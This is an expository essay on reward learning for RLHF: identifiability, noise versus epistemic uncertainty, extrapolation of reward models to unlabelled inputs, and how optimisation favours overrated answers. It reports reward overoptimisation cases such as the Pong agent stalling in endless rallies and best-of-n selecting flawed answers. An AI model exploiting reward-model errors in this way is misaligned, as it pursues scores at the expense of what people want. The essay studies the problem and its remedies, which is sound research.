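Noise in the labels helps to determine the scale of the reward. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds with a known noise level, the percentage of labellers who prefer A to B shows how much better A is. Comparisons from labellers who never made mistakes would show only the order of the outcomes. For example, if three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 2 and 3, noiseless comparisons fit the scores 0, 2 and 10 equally well. Suppose a policy must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble between the other two.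 The gamble is worth 1.5 under the true reward, so the certain outcome is better, but under the other scores the gamble is worth 5 and appears better.

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can also cause errors in another. For example, a learner may see which actions people choose but not how they value the outcomes. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, and both have a true reward of 1. Rewards of 101 and −99 have the same average, so they explain the same choices. If the first outcome's probability rises to 0.6 in a new environment, the action's learned average reward becomes 0.6 × 101 − 0.4 × 99 = 21, while the true average is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new probabilities differ from the old ones, this kind of ambiguity lets the learned average reward take any value. Asking people to compare the outcomes directly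 would expose this error.

Comparisons made in one environment still provide no information about steps that cannot occur there. If very different situations are reachable in another environment, the learned reward there will depend mostly on inductive bias, which is whatever leads training to one function compatible with the comparisons rather than another. Labels from the new environment would help, as they would in any region the existing labels don't cover.

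Armstrong and Mindermann describe a deeper ambiguity. They represent a person as a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A labeller who always picks the polite answer may value politeness and choose well, value rudeness and choose as badly as possible, or value nothing and pick polite answers by reflex.

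Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the strange ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing both lengthens the program only slightly, and the explanation in which the person values nothing is simpler than a realistic account of human biases. Their argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

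The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose better answers more often, which excludes the implausible case where labellers choose the opposite of what they value. A milder version of the problem is realistic. In the earlier example, labellers biased towards longer answers would make the same comparisons if they really valued length. To distinguish bias from preference, developers need a further assumption, such as that a careful judgement counts for more than a hasty one. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them.

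The claim that only epistemic uncertainty remains as a reward model grows is therefore too strong. A larger network doesn't remove noise from the labels, and it may reproduce the labellers' mistakes more closely. It also cannot determine features of the reward that don't affect any possible label. Unlike these problems, epistemic uncertainty would shrink if the developers collected more labels of the same kind on the right inputs.

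### The dispute over noise and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers disagree about whether noise and epistemic uncertainty can be cleanly separated, partly because the line between them moves when the problem changes. A coin toss normally counts as chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. The distinction is unambiguous only within a particular model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model may explain variation that a simpler one treats as noise. Adding the patient's age would do this in the earlier painkiller example.

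*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) makes a stronger criticism by listing seven schools of thought whose definitions conflict even in simple cases. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one that gives "yes" a probability of 1 and one that gives it a probability of 0. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if measured by how much the two models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain.

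The two definitions above, width and variance, can also give conflicting results. If only two functions remain, with equal probability, and they score an answer 0 and 6, the width is 6 and the variance is 9. If every score from 0 to 6 is equally likely, the width is still 6 but the variance falls to 3, although more functions are now possible. The variance is the expected squared loss, while the width is how far apart the scores could be, so the choice between them depends on what developers need to know.

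Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which the usual estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two estimates measured much the same thing. This is strong evidence against relying on those estimates to separate noise from epistemic uncertainty, but weaker evidence against the distinction itself, because two different quantities can be hard to estimate separately. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further and argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers care about. It proposes starting from a decision and its loss, and asking how far new data would reduce the expected loss.

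Some researchers still defend the distinction. *JUCAL* keeps it, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* proposes broadening the idea of epistemic uncertainty rather than abandoning it. Even Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful in training, particularly for deciding which inputs to label next, but they ask researchers to state exactly what they mean by them.

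Young objects to the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with more data. In the example with two kinds of input, it never disappears if the data keep coming from the same source. Defenders can reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, whatever their source. Young accepts that this saves the definition, but only by making it depend on which data one may collect. Many systems respond to high uncertainty by sampling more from the same source, as if any additional data would reduce it.

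Young therefore proposes three categories: noise, uncertainty that more data from the same source would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. Epistemic uncertainty, as defined above for reward models, includes both reducible kinds, because the definition refers to more labels "in the right place". The definition is clear enough to test what a larger network can do when the input, the model class and the type of label are fixed. These criticisms are all consistent with the claim that labels from one region can leave the reward in another region undetermined.

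## Why added parameters do not settle the reward of unlabelled inputs

Adding parameters to a reward model lets it represent more functions but provides no additional labels to distinguish between them. The argument that size alone cannot determine the score of an input far from all labelled inputs has three premises.

1. The training loss depends on a reward function only through its scores for labelled inputs.
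2. If a larger model class contains a smaller one, its compatible set at a fixed tolerance is at least as large.
3. A flexible enough class contains functions that fit every label and give a separate, unlabelled input any score whatsoever.

The labels therefore do not fix the separate input's score. Training still gives it a score, which depends on inductive bias. The first two premises are true almost by definition, with a few qualifications. The third is more open to question, because it fails if developers know enough about how quickly the true reward can change.

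### The loss depends only on labelled inputs

Suppose two reward functions agree on every answer in a dataset of comparisons, but one scores a new answer 3 and the other scores it −3. Both have the same Bradley-Terry loss, since no comparison includes the new answer.

Training still changes the new answer's score, because all scores depend on the same parameters. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score at x changes as each parameter changes. A small training step on a labelled input x₁ moves the parameters in proportion to ∇f(x₁), so it moves the score at any other input x in proportion to ∇f(x₁)·∇f(x), the sum of the products of matching entries. For a straight line a + bx, where x is again the length in units of 200 words, ∇f(x) = (1, x). With x₁ = 1, the product is 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 3. A step that raises the score of a 200-word answer by 0.1 therefore raises the score of a 600-word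 answer by 0.2, even though no 600-word answer is labelled. With a different network design, the same 0.1 rise would change the 600-word answer's score by a different amount.

Developers often add a penalty on large parameters to the loss, which can favor one of two functions that agree on every label. But the penalty reflects the developers' preference for one kind of function and contains no information about what people want. Pretraining is a more serious objection to the premise, because the parameters start from values fitted to vast amounts of text.

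### A larger class cannot narrow the compatible set

Any function in the smaller class that fits the labels to within ε also belongs to the larger class. Enlarging the class can therefore add functions to the compatible set but not remove any, so the set's width at each input stays the same or grows.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a classifier that draws a rectangle and labels everything inside it positive. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, every rectangle that fits their data gives the same answer for two of three new points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, the same data leave all three points uncertain. Similarly, they argue that deep networks are so flexible that the gap between the true function and the best one the network can represent "essentially disappears". Uncertainty about which function is best remains, however, and tends to be high where data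 are sparse.

The premise holds only if the tolerance ε stays fixed. A larger network usually fits the labels more closely, and if developers therefore lower ε from 0.1 to 0.01, they may end up with a narrower compatible set. Lowering ε to 0.01 for the smaller class would also narrow its compatible set, or empty it.

The premise also doesn't carry over to posterior variance. Suppose only two functions in a small class fit the labels, they are equally probable, and they score an answer −3 and 15. The variance is 81. A larger class adds a third function that also fits the labels, scores the answer 6, and has half the probability. The variance falls to 40.5, but the width is still 18. Since the labels are the same, the lower variance comes entirely from the prior.

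*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the "degree of underspecification" as the share of a model class, by volume, taken up by functions that fit the training and validation data but disagree on inputs from another distribution. Enlarging the class with functions that don't fit the data lowers this share without removing any of the disagreement.

### The same reward with four fits

In the polynomial example, adding labels and adding parameters have opposite effects. The true reward is again r*(x) = x(2 − x), now extended to 600-word answers, where x = 3 and the true reward is −3. The developers begin with exact labels of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1.

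| Model class | Labelled lengths | Functions that fit | Score at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0, 1 | x | 3 |
| Quadratics | 0, 1 | x + c·x(x − 1) | 3 + 6c |
| Quadratics | 0, 0.5, 1 | x(2 − x) | −3 |
| Cubics | 0, 0.5, 1 | x(2 − x) + d·x(x − 0.5)(x − 1) | −3 + 15d |

The only straight line that fits the two labels gives the 600-word answer a score of 3, which is wrong by 6. Quadratics that fit both labels can give it any score. For example, c = −1 gives the correct score of −3, and c = 97/6 gives 100.

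As before, a third label at 100 words leaves c = −1 as the only value that fits. The reward model now scores every length correctly, including lengths far beyond the longest labelled answer. If the developers then move to cubics, the score at 600 words (x = 3) can again take any value, because the new term is 15d there but zero at all three labels, so the labels do not constrain d.

The same construction works for any number of labels. The product (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) is zero at every labelled length and at no other, so adding a multiple of it to a function that fits the labels gives another that also fits them. Polynomials of degree n can therefore match n labels and still take any value at one more input.

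The straight line and the quadratic with three labels both had zero width because the developers had assumed the reward had that shape. The quadratic extrapolated correctly because the assumption was true. If the true reward were instead x(2 − x) + x(x − 0.5)(x − 1), the three labels would be the same, but a 600-word answer would earn 12, and the quadratic reward model would still score it −3. Developers who see only the labels cannot tell which of these two rewards is the true one.

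Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, distinguish two conditions for correct extrapolation. The function class must contain the true function (representability), and the data must single it out (observability). In their example, a network may be able to represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but after training on three teeth it will not produce the other forty-seven. In the polynomial example, straight lines fail representability, and moving from quadratics to cubics without a new label preserves representability but loses observability.

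Rocha and colleagues claim that a model generalises outside its training data only if its internal representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This is a demanding standard for a reward model, which can be useful if it only ranks answers correctly. With labels at 200 and 400 words, the best straight line is 2 − x, where x is length in units of 200 words. It gives a 600-word answer −1 instead of the true reward of −3, but still ranks it below a 400-word one. A model class that cannot represent the true reward can therefore be good enough for some purposes, but one cannot tell which ones from the labels.

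### Networks that can give any score

Neural networks have the same freedom as polynomials once they have enough hidden units. The theorem of Hornik and colleagues already implies that n hidden units can match any values at n inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) give a simple construction in which a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can match any values at n distinct inputs, where d is the number of input dimensions. If we apply this second result to the n labelled inputs and one unlabelled input, two more weights are enough to give the unlabelled input any score we like.

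The construction uses ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each unit adds zero below its breakpoint and a linear term above it. Zhang and colleagues project the inputs onto a line, place one breakpoint just before each input, and choose the slopes from left to right. Each slope sets the network's output at the input just after its breakpoint without changing the outputs at earlier inputs.

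For the labels at 0 and 1 and the unlabelled input at 3, we can put breakpoints at −1, 0.5 and 2:

f(x) = w₁·max(0, x + 1) + w₂·max(0, x − 0.5) + w₃·max(0, x − 2).

At x = 0 only the first unit is active, so f(0) = w₁ and fitting the label requires w₁ = 0. At x = 1, f(1) = 0.5w₂, so w₂ = 2. For the 600-word answer, at x = 3, f(3) = 5 + w₃. A network with w₃ = −8 gives this answer the correct score, −3, and a network with w₃ = 95 gives it 100, although both fit the two labels perfectly.

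Experiments show that ordinary training can fit every training label and produce a network that performs either well or terribly on other inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. With the true labels, and without techniques to limit overfitting, it correctly classified every training image and about 86% of the test images. When they replaced the labels with random ones and changed nothing else about the training, the network again fitted every training label, but its test accuracy was about 10%, the level of chance. They also point out that a bad solution is easy to construct on purpose, by fitting the real training data together with randomly labelled test data.

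### Which function training chooses

Training selects systematically among the functions that fit the labels, and the one it selects may be right even far from the labelled inputs. Zhang and colleagues explain this selection for linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. If all the weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent (the standard training method) adds a multiple of some labelled input's features to the weights. If training reaches a perfect fit, the final weights have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit the labels perfectly.

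Training on the two labels at 0 and 1 with the features 1, x and x² gives 0.5x + 0.5x², under which the 600-word answer scores 6. Adding x³ spreads the weight over three powers and raises the score to 13, and adding x⁴ raises it to 30. With every power up to x¹⁰, the score is about 8,857. The true reward is −3, so each added parameter makes the prediction worse.

Training can also reach a different function even when the class stays the same. If the developers write the quadratics with the features 1, x and x(x − 1), training on the same two labels reaches f(x) = x and a score of 3 instead of 6. A small sum of squared weights doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Zhang and colleagues found in an experiment with handwritten digits that better preprocessing of the images halved the test error, while the size of the weights, measured as the square root of that sum, rose from about 220 to 390.

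High powers of x grow far faster than the predictions of neural networks. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the predictions of fully connected ReLU networks become almost exactly linear soon after leaving the range of the training data. They proved that the predictions of infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps approach a straight line along any direction from the origin, and they observed the same behaviour in experiments with networks of different widths and depths. These networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots, but they did extrapolate linear functions, provided the training data covered enough directions.

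Suppose the developers train such a network on thousands of labelled answers of 0 to 200 words, and the true reward levels off as length approaches 200 words. If the network continues in a straight line beyond 200 words, with its slope at that length, it gives a 600-word answer a reward of about 1. A larger network that fits the labelled range more closely will do the same.

One of Xu and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the polynomial example. They trained networks of squaring units on a quadratic target. Two-layer networks extrapolated well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. They also found that graph neural networks could extrapolate on tasks such as finding shortest paths if their design included the right nonlinear operation. Choosing that operation requires knowledge of the task or an extensive search over designs.

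Rocha and colleagues show that a network's predictions outside its training range depend heavily on its type of unit. They trained networks with 64 hidden units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, and all of them did so almost exactly. Outside this range, a ReLU network continues with a slope of about 6, which gives roughly 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at around 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU common in transformers, followed the curve better at first but reached only about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

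Transformer reward models may behave differently from these. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments in which the predictions of networks with many input dimensions approached a constant as the inputs became more unusual. This constant was roughly the best single guess for the training data. They attribute this partly to normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values within bounds. A reward model that did this would give a very unusual answer a middling score, whether the answer was excellent or dangerous.

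Larger networks can still generalise better than smaller ones. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) trained 180 networks of various widths that all fitted their CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, and the widest generalised best to the test images. The wider networks had a larger compatible set, but training led to better functions within it. However, the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the result concerns a region that the labels cover.

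A model's performance on inputs like its training data can be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that training procedures often return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave very differently in deployment, with examples from fields including medical imaging, language processing and genomics. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared two reward models in a simulated feeding task, one trained on comparisons with labelling errors and the other on comparisons without them. The model trained on the comparisons with errors was closer to the true reward on the kinds of behaviour that the comparisons covered, but further from it on the behaviour that arose during reinforcement learning.

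### Infinitely wide networks

Mathematicians can check whether the missing information would matter less in an infinitely large network, because some infinite networks are easier to analyse than finite ones. These networks become Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The scores at any finite list of inputs then follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the scores at x and x′, which determines how much a label at one input reveals about the score at another.

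Radford Neal proved the first result of this kind in the 1990s. He considered a network with one hidden layer and independent random weights, whose output is a sum of contributions from the hidden units. If the variance of each contribution shrinks in proportion to the number of units, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian as that number grows without limit. Lee and colleagues extended the result to deep networks whose layers become infinitely wide one after another. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved it for layers that widen together. The paper also compared finite Bayesian networks with the corresponding Gaussian processes on six datasets. The two agreed closely on five, but the computation required limited the comparison to small problems.

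Once the developers have labels, the posterior variance of the score at x is

k(x, x) − k_xᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_x.

Here k_x lists the kernel's values between x and each labelled input, K is the matrix of its values between every pair of labelled inputs, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the variance before any labels, and the second is how much the labels reduce it. The number of parameters doesn't appear because it is already infinite. The labelled scores don't appear either, so for a given kernel and noise level, the variance at x depends only on which inputs are labelled.

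Take the squared-exponential kernel with a length scale and prior variance of 1, k(x, x′) = e^(−(x − x′)²/2), and noiseless labels at 0 and 1. Write p and q for the kernel's values between x and the two labels, and a for its value between the labels, which is e^(−0.5), or 0.607. The formula becomes

variance = 1 − (p² + q² − 2apq)/(1 − a²).

For a 100-word answer (x = 0.5), p and q are both 0.882, and the variance is about 0.03. For a 600-word answer (x = 3), p is 0.011, q is 0.135, and the variance is about 0.97. The labels have removed 97% of the uncertainty at 100 words but only 3% at 600. A third label at 100 words would lower the variance at 600 words only to 0.93, but one at 500 words would lower it to 0.19.

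Even a variance of 0.97 is too small here. The posterior mean at 600 words is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.99, so the true reward of −3 is more than three standard deviations below the mean. Under the prior, rewards are rarely more than 2 away from zero.

The kernel also affects whether labels in one region can determine the score in another. Functions drawn from the squared-exponential prior are so smooth that, in theory, exact labels at every length up to 200 words would determine the score at 600. The kernel e^(−|x − x′|) gives much rougher functions. The variance at 600 words is then 0.98, and no number of additional labels below 200 words would change it. Both priors can fit any finite set of labels, but they assume different degrees of smoothness.

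Real networks have other kernels. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams derived the kernel for sigmoid units and found that the correlation between two inputs far from the origin depends mainly on the angle between them, not on their distance. He obtained the squared-exponential kernel from networks with bell-shaped units, but only in a limiting case where the central limit theorem no longer applies.

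Lee and colleagues give the kernel for ReLU networks. With one hidden layer, and the scaled variances of all weights and biases set to 1, it is

k(x, x′) = 1 + [|x − x′| + (π − θ)(1 + xx′)]/(2π),

where θ is the angle between the vectors (1, x) and (1, x′). With the same two labels, the posterior variance is about 0.008 at 100 words and 0.53 at 600 words. The second figure is only 9% of the prior variance there, which is 6. The posterior mean at 600 words is 2.8, close to the straight line's prediction of 3, and the true reward is about eight standard deviations below it. This infinite network can represent a score of −3, but its prior makes nearly straight continuations so much more likely that it is confidently wrong.

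Lee and colleagues did find that the posterior variance of their infinite networks correlated strongly with the error on test images. But those images again came from the same source as the training images, where a kernel that suits the data can distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

### When smoothness limits the score

Premise 3 puts no limit on how quickly a score may change. In the three-unit network above, a score of 100 at 600 words requires a slope of 97 between 400 and 600 words. If the developers know the true reward never changes by more than L per unit of distance, they can rule out any function that changes faster. The true reward at an unlabelled input x then differs from the reward at any labelled input by at most L times the distance between them.

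The steepest slope of x(2 − x) between 0 and 600 words is 4 in absolute value, so we can set L = 4. Given a label of 1 at 200 words, the reward of a 600-word answer, which is two units (400 words) away, must lie between −7 and 9. At 225 words, it must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. With this bound, the labels constrain the reward at every length, but much more loosely at lengths far from the labelled ones.

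If the assumed L is too small, the true reward can fall outside the range. The smallest L consistent with the two labels is 1, which puts the reward at 600 words between −1 and 3. Developers with many labels below 200 words might instead estimate L as the steepest slope there, which is 2. This gives a range of −3 to 5 at 600 words, which only just includes the true reward. At 800 words the range is −5 to 7, but the true reward is −8. Developers can use labels to rule out an L that is too small, but not to confirm that L is large enough outside the region the labels cover.

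A limit on the reward function's curvature narrows the range of possible rewards between labels. Rocha and colleagues use a standard bound on the error of a straight line drawn between two exact labels a distance h apart. The error is at most h²M/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative between them. For x(2 − x), M = 2, so the bound is 0.25 for labels at 0 and 200 words. The error reaches this bound at 100 words, where the line gives 0.5 and the true reward is 0.75. Halving the distance between labels cuts the bound to a quarter.

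Beyond the labelled inputs, the corresponding bound for the same line is M/2 × |x(x − 1)|, which grows with the square of the distance. At 600 words the bound is 6, so the reward lies between −3 and 9, even though the same assumption almost determines the reward between the labelled inputs.

These ranges depend on L or M, not on the number of parameters. A network with three hidden units can have a slope of 97, while one with billions of parameters can satisfy L = 4. Developers who want to use the limit have to build it into training or check it afterwards, because a smooth true reward does not make the trained function smooth. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce an example in which replacing "this" with "that" in a film review changed a classifier's correct "negative" to "positive".

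The limit is also harder to use when answers differ in many ways. With L = 4, a label within 25 words determines an answer's reward to within 0.5. Suppose instead that answers differ in ten features, each ranging over one unit, and that the distance between two answers is their largest difference in any feature. The developers would then need about 4¹⁰ labels, or roughly a million, to have one equally close to every possible answer.

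For text, the developers must also decide how to measure distance. If they count changed words, "take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" are one word apart, but the true reward might fall from 3 to −3. L would then have to be at least 6 per word, and an answer ten words away from the nearest labelled one could have a reward up to 60 higher or lower. They could instead measure distance in one of the network's internal representations, choosing one that puts "two" and "twenty" far apart in medical advice. That could make a much smaller L plausible, but only if the representation also separates other answers whose rewards differ greatly, including unlabelled kinds of answers.

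## How optimisation moves a policy into unlabelled regions

A reward model can give badly wrong scores to unusual answers without doing much harm, as long as the policy doesn't produce those answers. Optimisation makes such answers more common when the wrong scores are high, because it favours answers by score alone, whether they are good or overrated. This matters most in unlabelled regions, where a score can be high without any evidence that people would like the answer.

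### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose the true rewards of the starting policy's ordinary answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores these answers exactly right. One answer in 1,000 is of a different kind, which resembles no labelled answer. Its true reward is −5, but the reward model scores it 10.

In a test on random pairs of answers, this reward model ranks 99.8% of the pairs correctly. Under random sampling, the flawed answers lower the average true reward by only 0.005. The results are very different under best-of-n selection.

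| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of drawing a flawed one | Average score of the answer kept | Its average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.005 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.22 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 7.51 | −1.97 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.00 | −5.00 |

The chance of drawing at least one flawed answer in n samples is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Selection picks a flawed answer whenever one is drawn, because even the best of 1,000 ordinary answers scores only 3.24 on average. Up to n = 100, selection mostly finds better ordinary answers, and the true reward rises. At n = 1,000, selection picks a flawed answer 63% of the time, and the true reward is lower than with no selection. Developers who see only the scores would think the answers were still improving.

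An error in the opposite direction matters much less. If the rare answers had a true reward of 10 and a score of −5, best-of-1,000 would pass over them and return an ordinary answer worth about 3.24. The developers would miss some excellent answers but would not get terrible ones. Optimising against a reward model can therefore produce bad answers even when the model's errors average out to zero, because optimisation favours answers whose reward is overestimated.

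### Error-regret mismatch

When does a low average error in the reward model guarantee a good policy? Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied this question for reward learning in general. They measure how bad a policy is by its regret,

regret(π) = (J_best − J(π)) / (J_best − J_worst).

J(π) is the policy's average total true reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. J_best and J_worst are the highest and lowest values of J that any policy can achieve, so regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

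Error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has a low error on its training distribution, but a policy that is optimal for it has high regret. Fluri and colleagues call a training distribution D safe, for a tolerated error ε and a regret limit L, if this cannot happen. That is, every reward model r̂ with

E_D[|r̂ − r*|] / (range of r*) ≤ ε

must lead only to policies with regret below L. The range of r* is the highest true reward minus the lowest. A single misleading reward model is enough to make D unsafe.

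Their positive result is that if D gives every possible input some probability, then for any L there is an ε small enough to make D safe. The reason is that an average error of ε leaves room for an error of at most ε/D_min at any one input, where D_min is the probability of the rarest input. Once ε is far smaller than D_min, the reward model is accurate everywhere, so a policy that is best for the reward model is also close to the best for the true reward. Specifically, D is safe if

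ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of r*) × D_min × L.

This bound is tight up to a factor of √2. The range of J is at most the range of r* divided by 1 − γ, so the right-hand side is at most D_min × L/√2. With a million possible inputs, D_min is at most one in a million, and the bound guarantees a regret below 0.1 only if ε is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. A language model can give far more than a million different answers to an ordinary prompt, so ε would have to be even smaller.

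The negative result applies when ε and L are fixed in advance. Suppose a policy with a regret of at least L visits only inputs whose total probability under D is less than ε. A reward model could be correct on every other input but assign these the highest true reward available. Its error on them is at most the full reward range, so its average relative error is below ε. No policy scores higher under this model than the high-regret policy, so D is unsafe. In the selection example, a policy that gives only flawed answers makes the starting policy's distribution unsafe for any ε above 0.001.

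Choosing a better D doesn't always help. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that visit entirely different inputs, every choice of D is unsafe, because the probabilities of their inputs add up to at most 1 and so cannot all exceed ε. With ε = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues argue that this is realistic for chatbots, which can give a harmful answer in many languages and styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one of these styles is likely to be very rare in the training data.

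### What a penalty for moving away changes

The KL penalty makes rare answers harder to reach, because the best policy under it only reweights the starting policy's answers in proportion to e^(r(y)/β). In the selection example, flawed answers make up 0.7% of the policy's output at β = 5, 12% at β = 2 and 93% at β = 1. The average true reward over the same values falls from 0.16 to −0.14 to −4.58.

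No value of β raises the average above about 0.2, while best-of-100 reaches 1.79. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a flawed answer with a score of 10 does no more damage than one with a score of 6. Under the KL penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score, so an extreme overestimate does much more damage than a moderate one.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that, with penalised optimisation, a small enough ε guarantees that the new policy has lower regret than the starting one, if D covers every input and the starting policy is not already optimal under the penalised objective. For a fixed ε, however, D can still be unsafe, and the penalty only lowers the threshold. D is unsafe without a penalty if the inputs that the worst policy visits have a total probability below ε under D, and they prove that it is unsafe with one if that probability is at most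 ε/(1 + C), where C depends on the task, the worst policy, L, and the form and weight of the penalty.

They also prove a version for RLHF, with Bradley-Terry comparisons and a KL penalty of weight β. The starting policy's own answers are an unsafe source of training data if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain bad answer with probability one in a billion, and all other answers score 0. A score of 20.7 × β, or about 10.4 when β = 0.5, makes that answer half of the new policy's output. The error in the predicted choice probability is at most 1 for any comparison that includes the bad answer, however high its score, so the average error over comparisons of the starting policy's answers is at most about two in a billion.

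These results depend on ε, L, how D spreads its probability over inputs, and features of the task and the penalty, but not on the number of parameters in the reward model. A larger network may help developers reach a smaller ε if approximation error was the obstacle. At a fixed ε, it offers no protection, because the definition of safety already covers reward models of every size with that error. To make an unsafe distribution safe at the same ε and L, developers have to change which inputs people label.

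These worst-case results show that a reward model with a low average error could be misleading, not that training would produce such a model. Fluri and colleagues leave open how many RLHF failures have this cause, and describe their results as weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. They also found a set of linear inequalities that D satisfies exactly when it is safe for optimisation without a penalty. But writing down these inequalities requires the true reward, which the developers are trying to learn.

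### Labels from where the policy has gone

Developers can label the regions the policy reaches instead of labelling every region in advance. In the selection example, they could run best-of-1,000 on 100 similar prompts and ask people to label the 100 winners, about 63 of which would be flawed. They would need about 63,000 labels to find as many flawed answers by random sampling. If the new labels lower the score of flawed answers to −5, best-of-1,000 returns an average true reward of about 3.24 instead of −1.97.

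Labelling the winners works because optimisation picks out overrated answers, but it can pick out only those that are sampled. A second kind of flawed answer that occurs once in ten million draws would have about a 1% chance of appearing among the 100,000 draws. It would probably go uncorrected in this round of labelling and cause problems later, when the developers optimised harder.

In an early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games using comparisons between clips one to two seconds long. The agent and the reward model normally learned together, with new comparisons throughout training, but one variant used only comparisons from the beginning of training. On Pong, this variant sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so it played extremely long rallies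 that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Christiano and colleagues attribute this failure to the agent's behaviour changing during training, which meant the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early clips presumably showed it losing many points and winning few. Labelling mistakes cannot explain the failure, because in these tests a program chose between clips according to the game's real score.

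### Labels on behaviour that nobody has tried

Labelling during training corrects a mistake only after an agent has started to exploit it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method in which a person judges behaviour that no agent has tried. ReQueST first uses recorded behaviour to train a generative model of what situations look like and how actions change them. It then uses that model to generate hypothetical trajectories. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and ReQueST retrains the reward model on the labels.

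ReQueST looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- those with the greatest ensemble disagreement, meaning the spread of predictions from several separately trained reward models;
- those with the highest predicted reward, which may turn out to be overrated;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of unsafe behaviour to the data;
- those least like anything already labelled.

For each kind, it searches for the trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how well the trajectory meets the aim, p is its probability under the generative model, and λ sets the weight given to realism. The search for high predicted reward does what an optimised policy would do, without the need to run the policy.

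In one test, Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two other methods on a navigation task. The map was square, with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. The agent started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right during the test. The two other methods labelled real trajectories from the training environment, one using an agent that optimised the current reward model and the other using random actions. Neither method learned about any unsafe states, and their reward models wrongly extrapolated that going further up and to the right, past the goal, was good. Their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

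Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that ordinary behaviour in training would rarely reach the trap, and they used a program to simulate the user. The method also needs a generative model that covers the region being queried. In a test with handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but they trained the generative model on all ten digits. The best degree of realism varied by task. Unrealistic queries were essential in the navigation task, but in a car-racing game the best results came from trajectories that followed the generative model's dynamics. People may also find unrealistic images hard to label.

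### Repeated labelling for language models

Sampling an unusual answer from a language model takes little compute and is usually harmless, so developers can optimise the policy, label its new answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for the benefit of such rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the benefit over four rounds. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers and supplied the true reward. The reward models being trained were much smaller.

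In the first round, the true reward dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at such distances. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained with every design.

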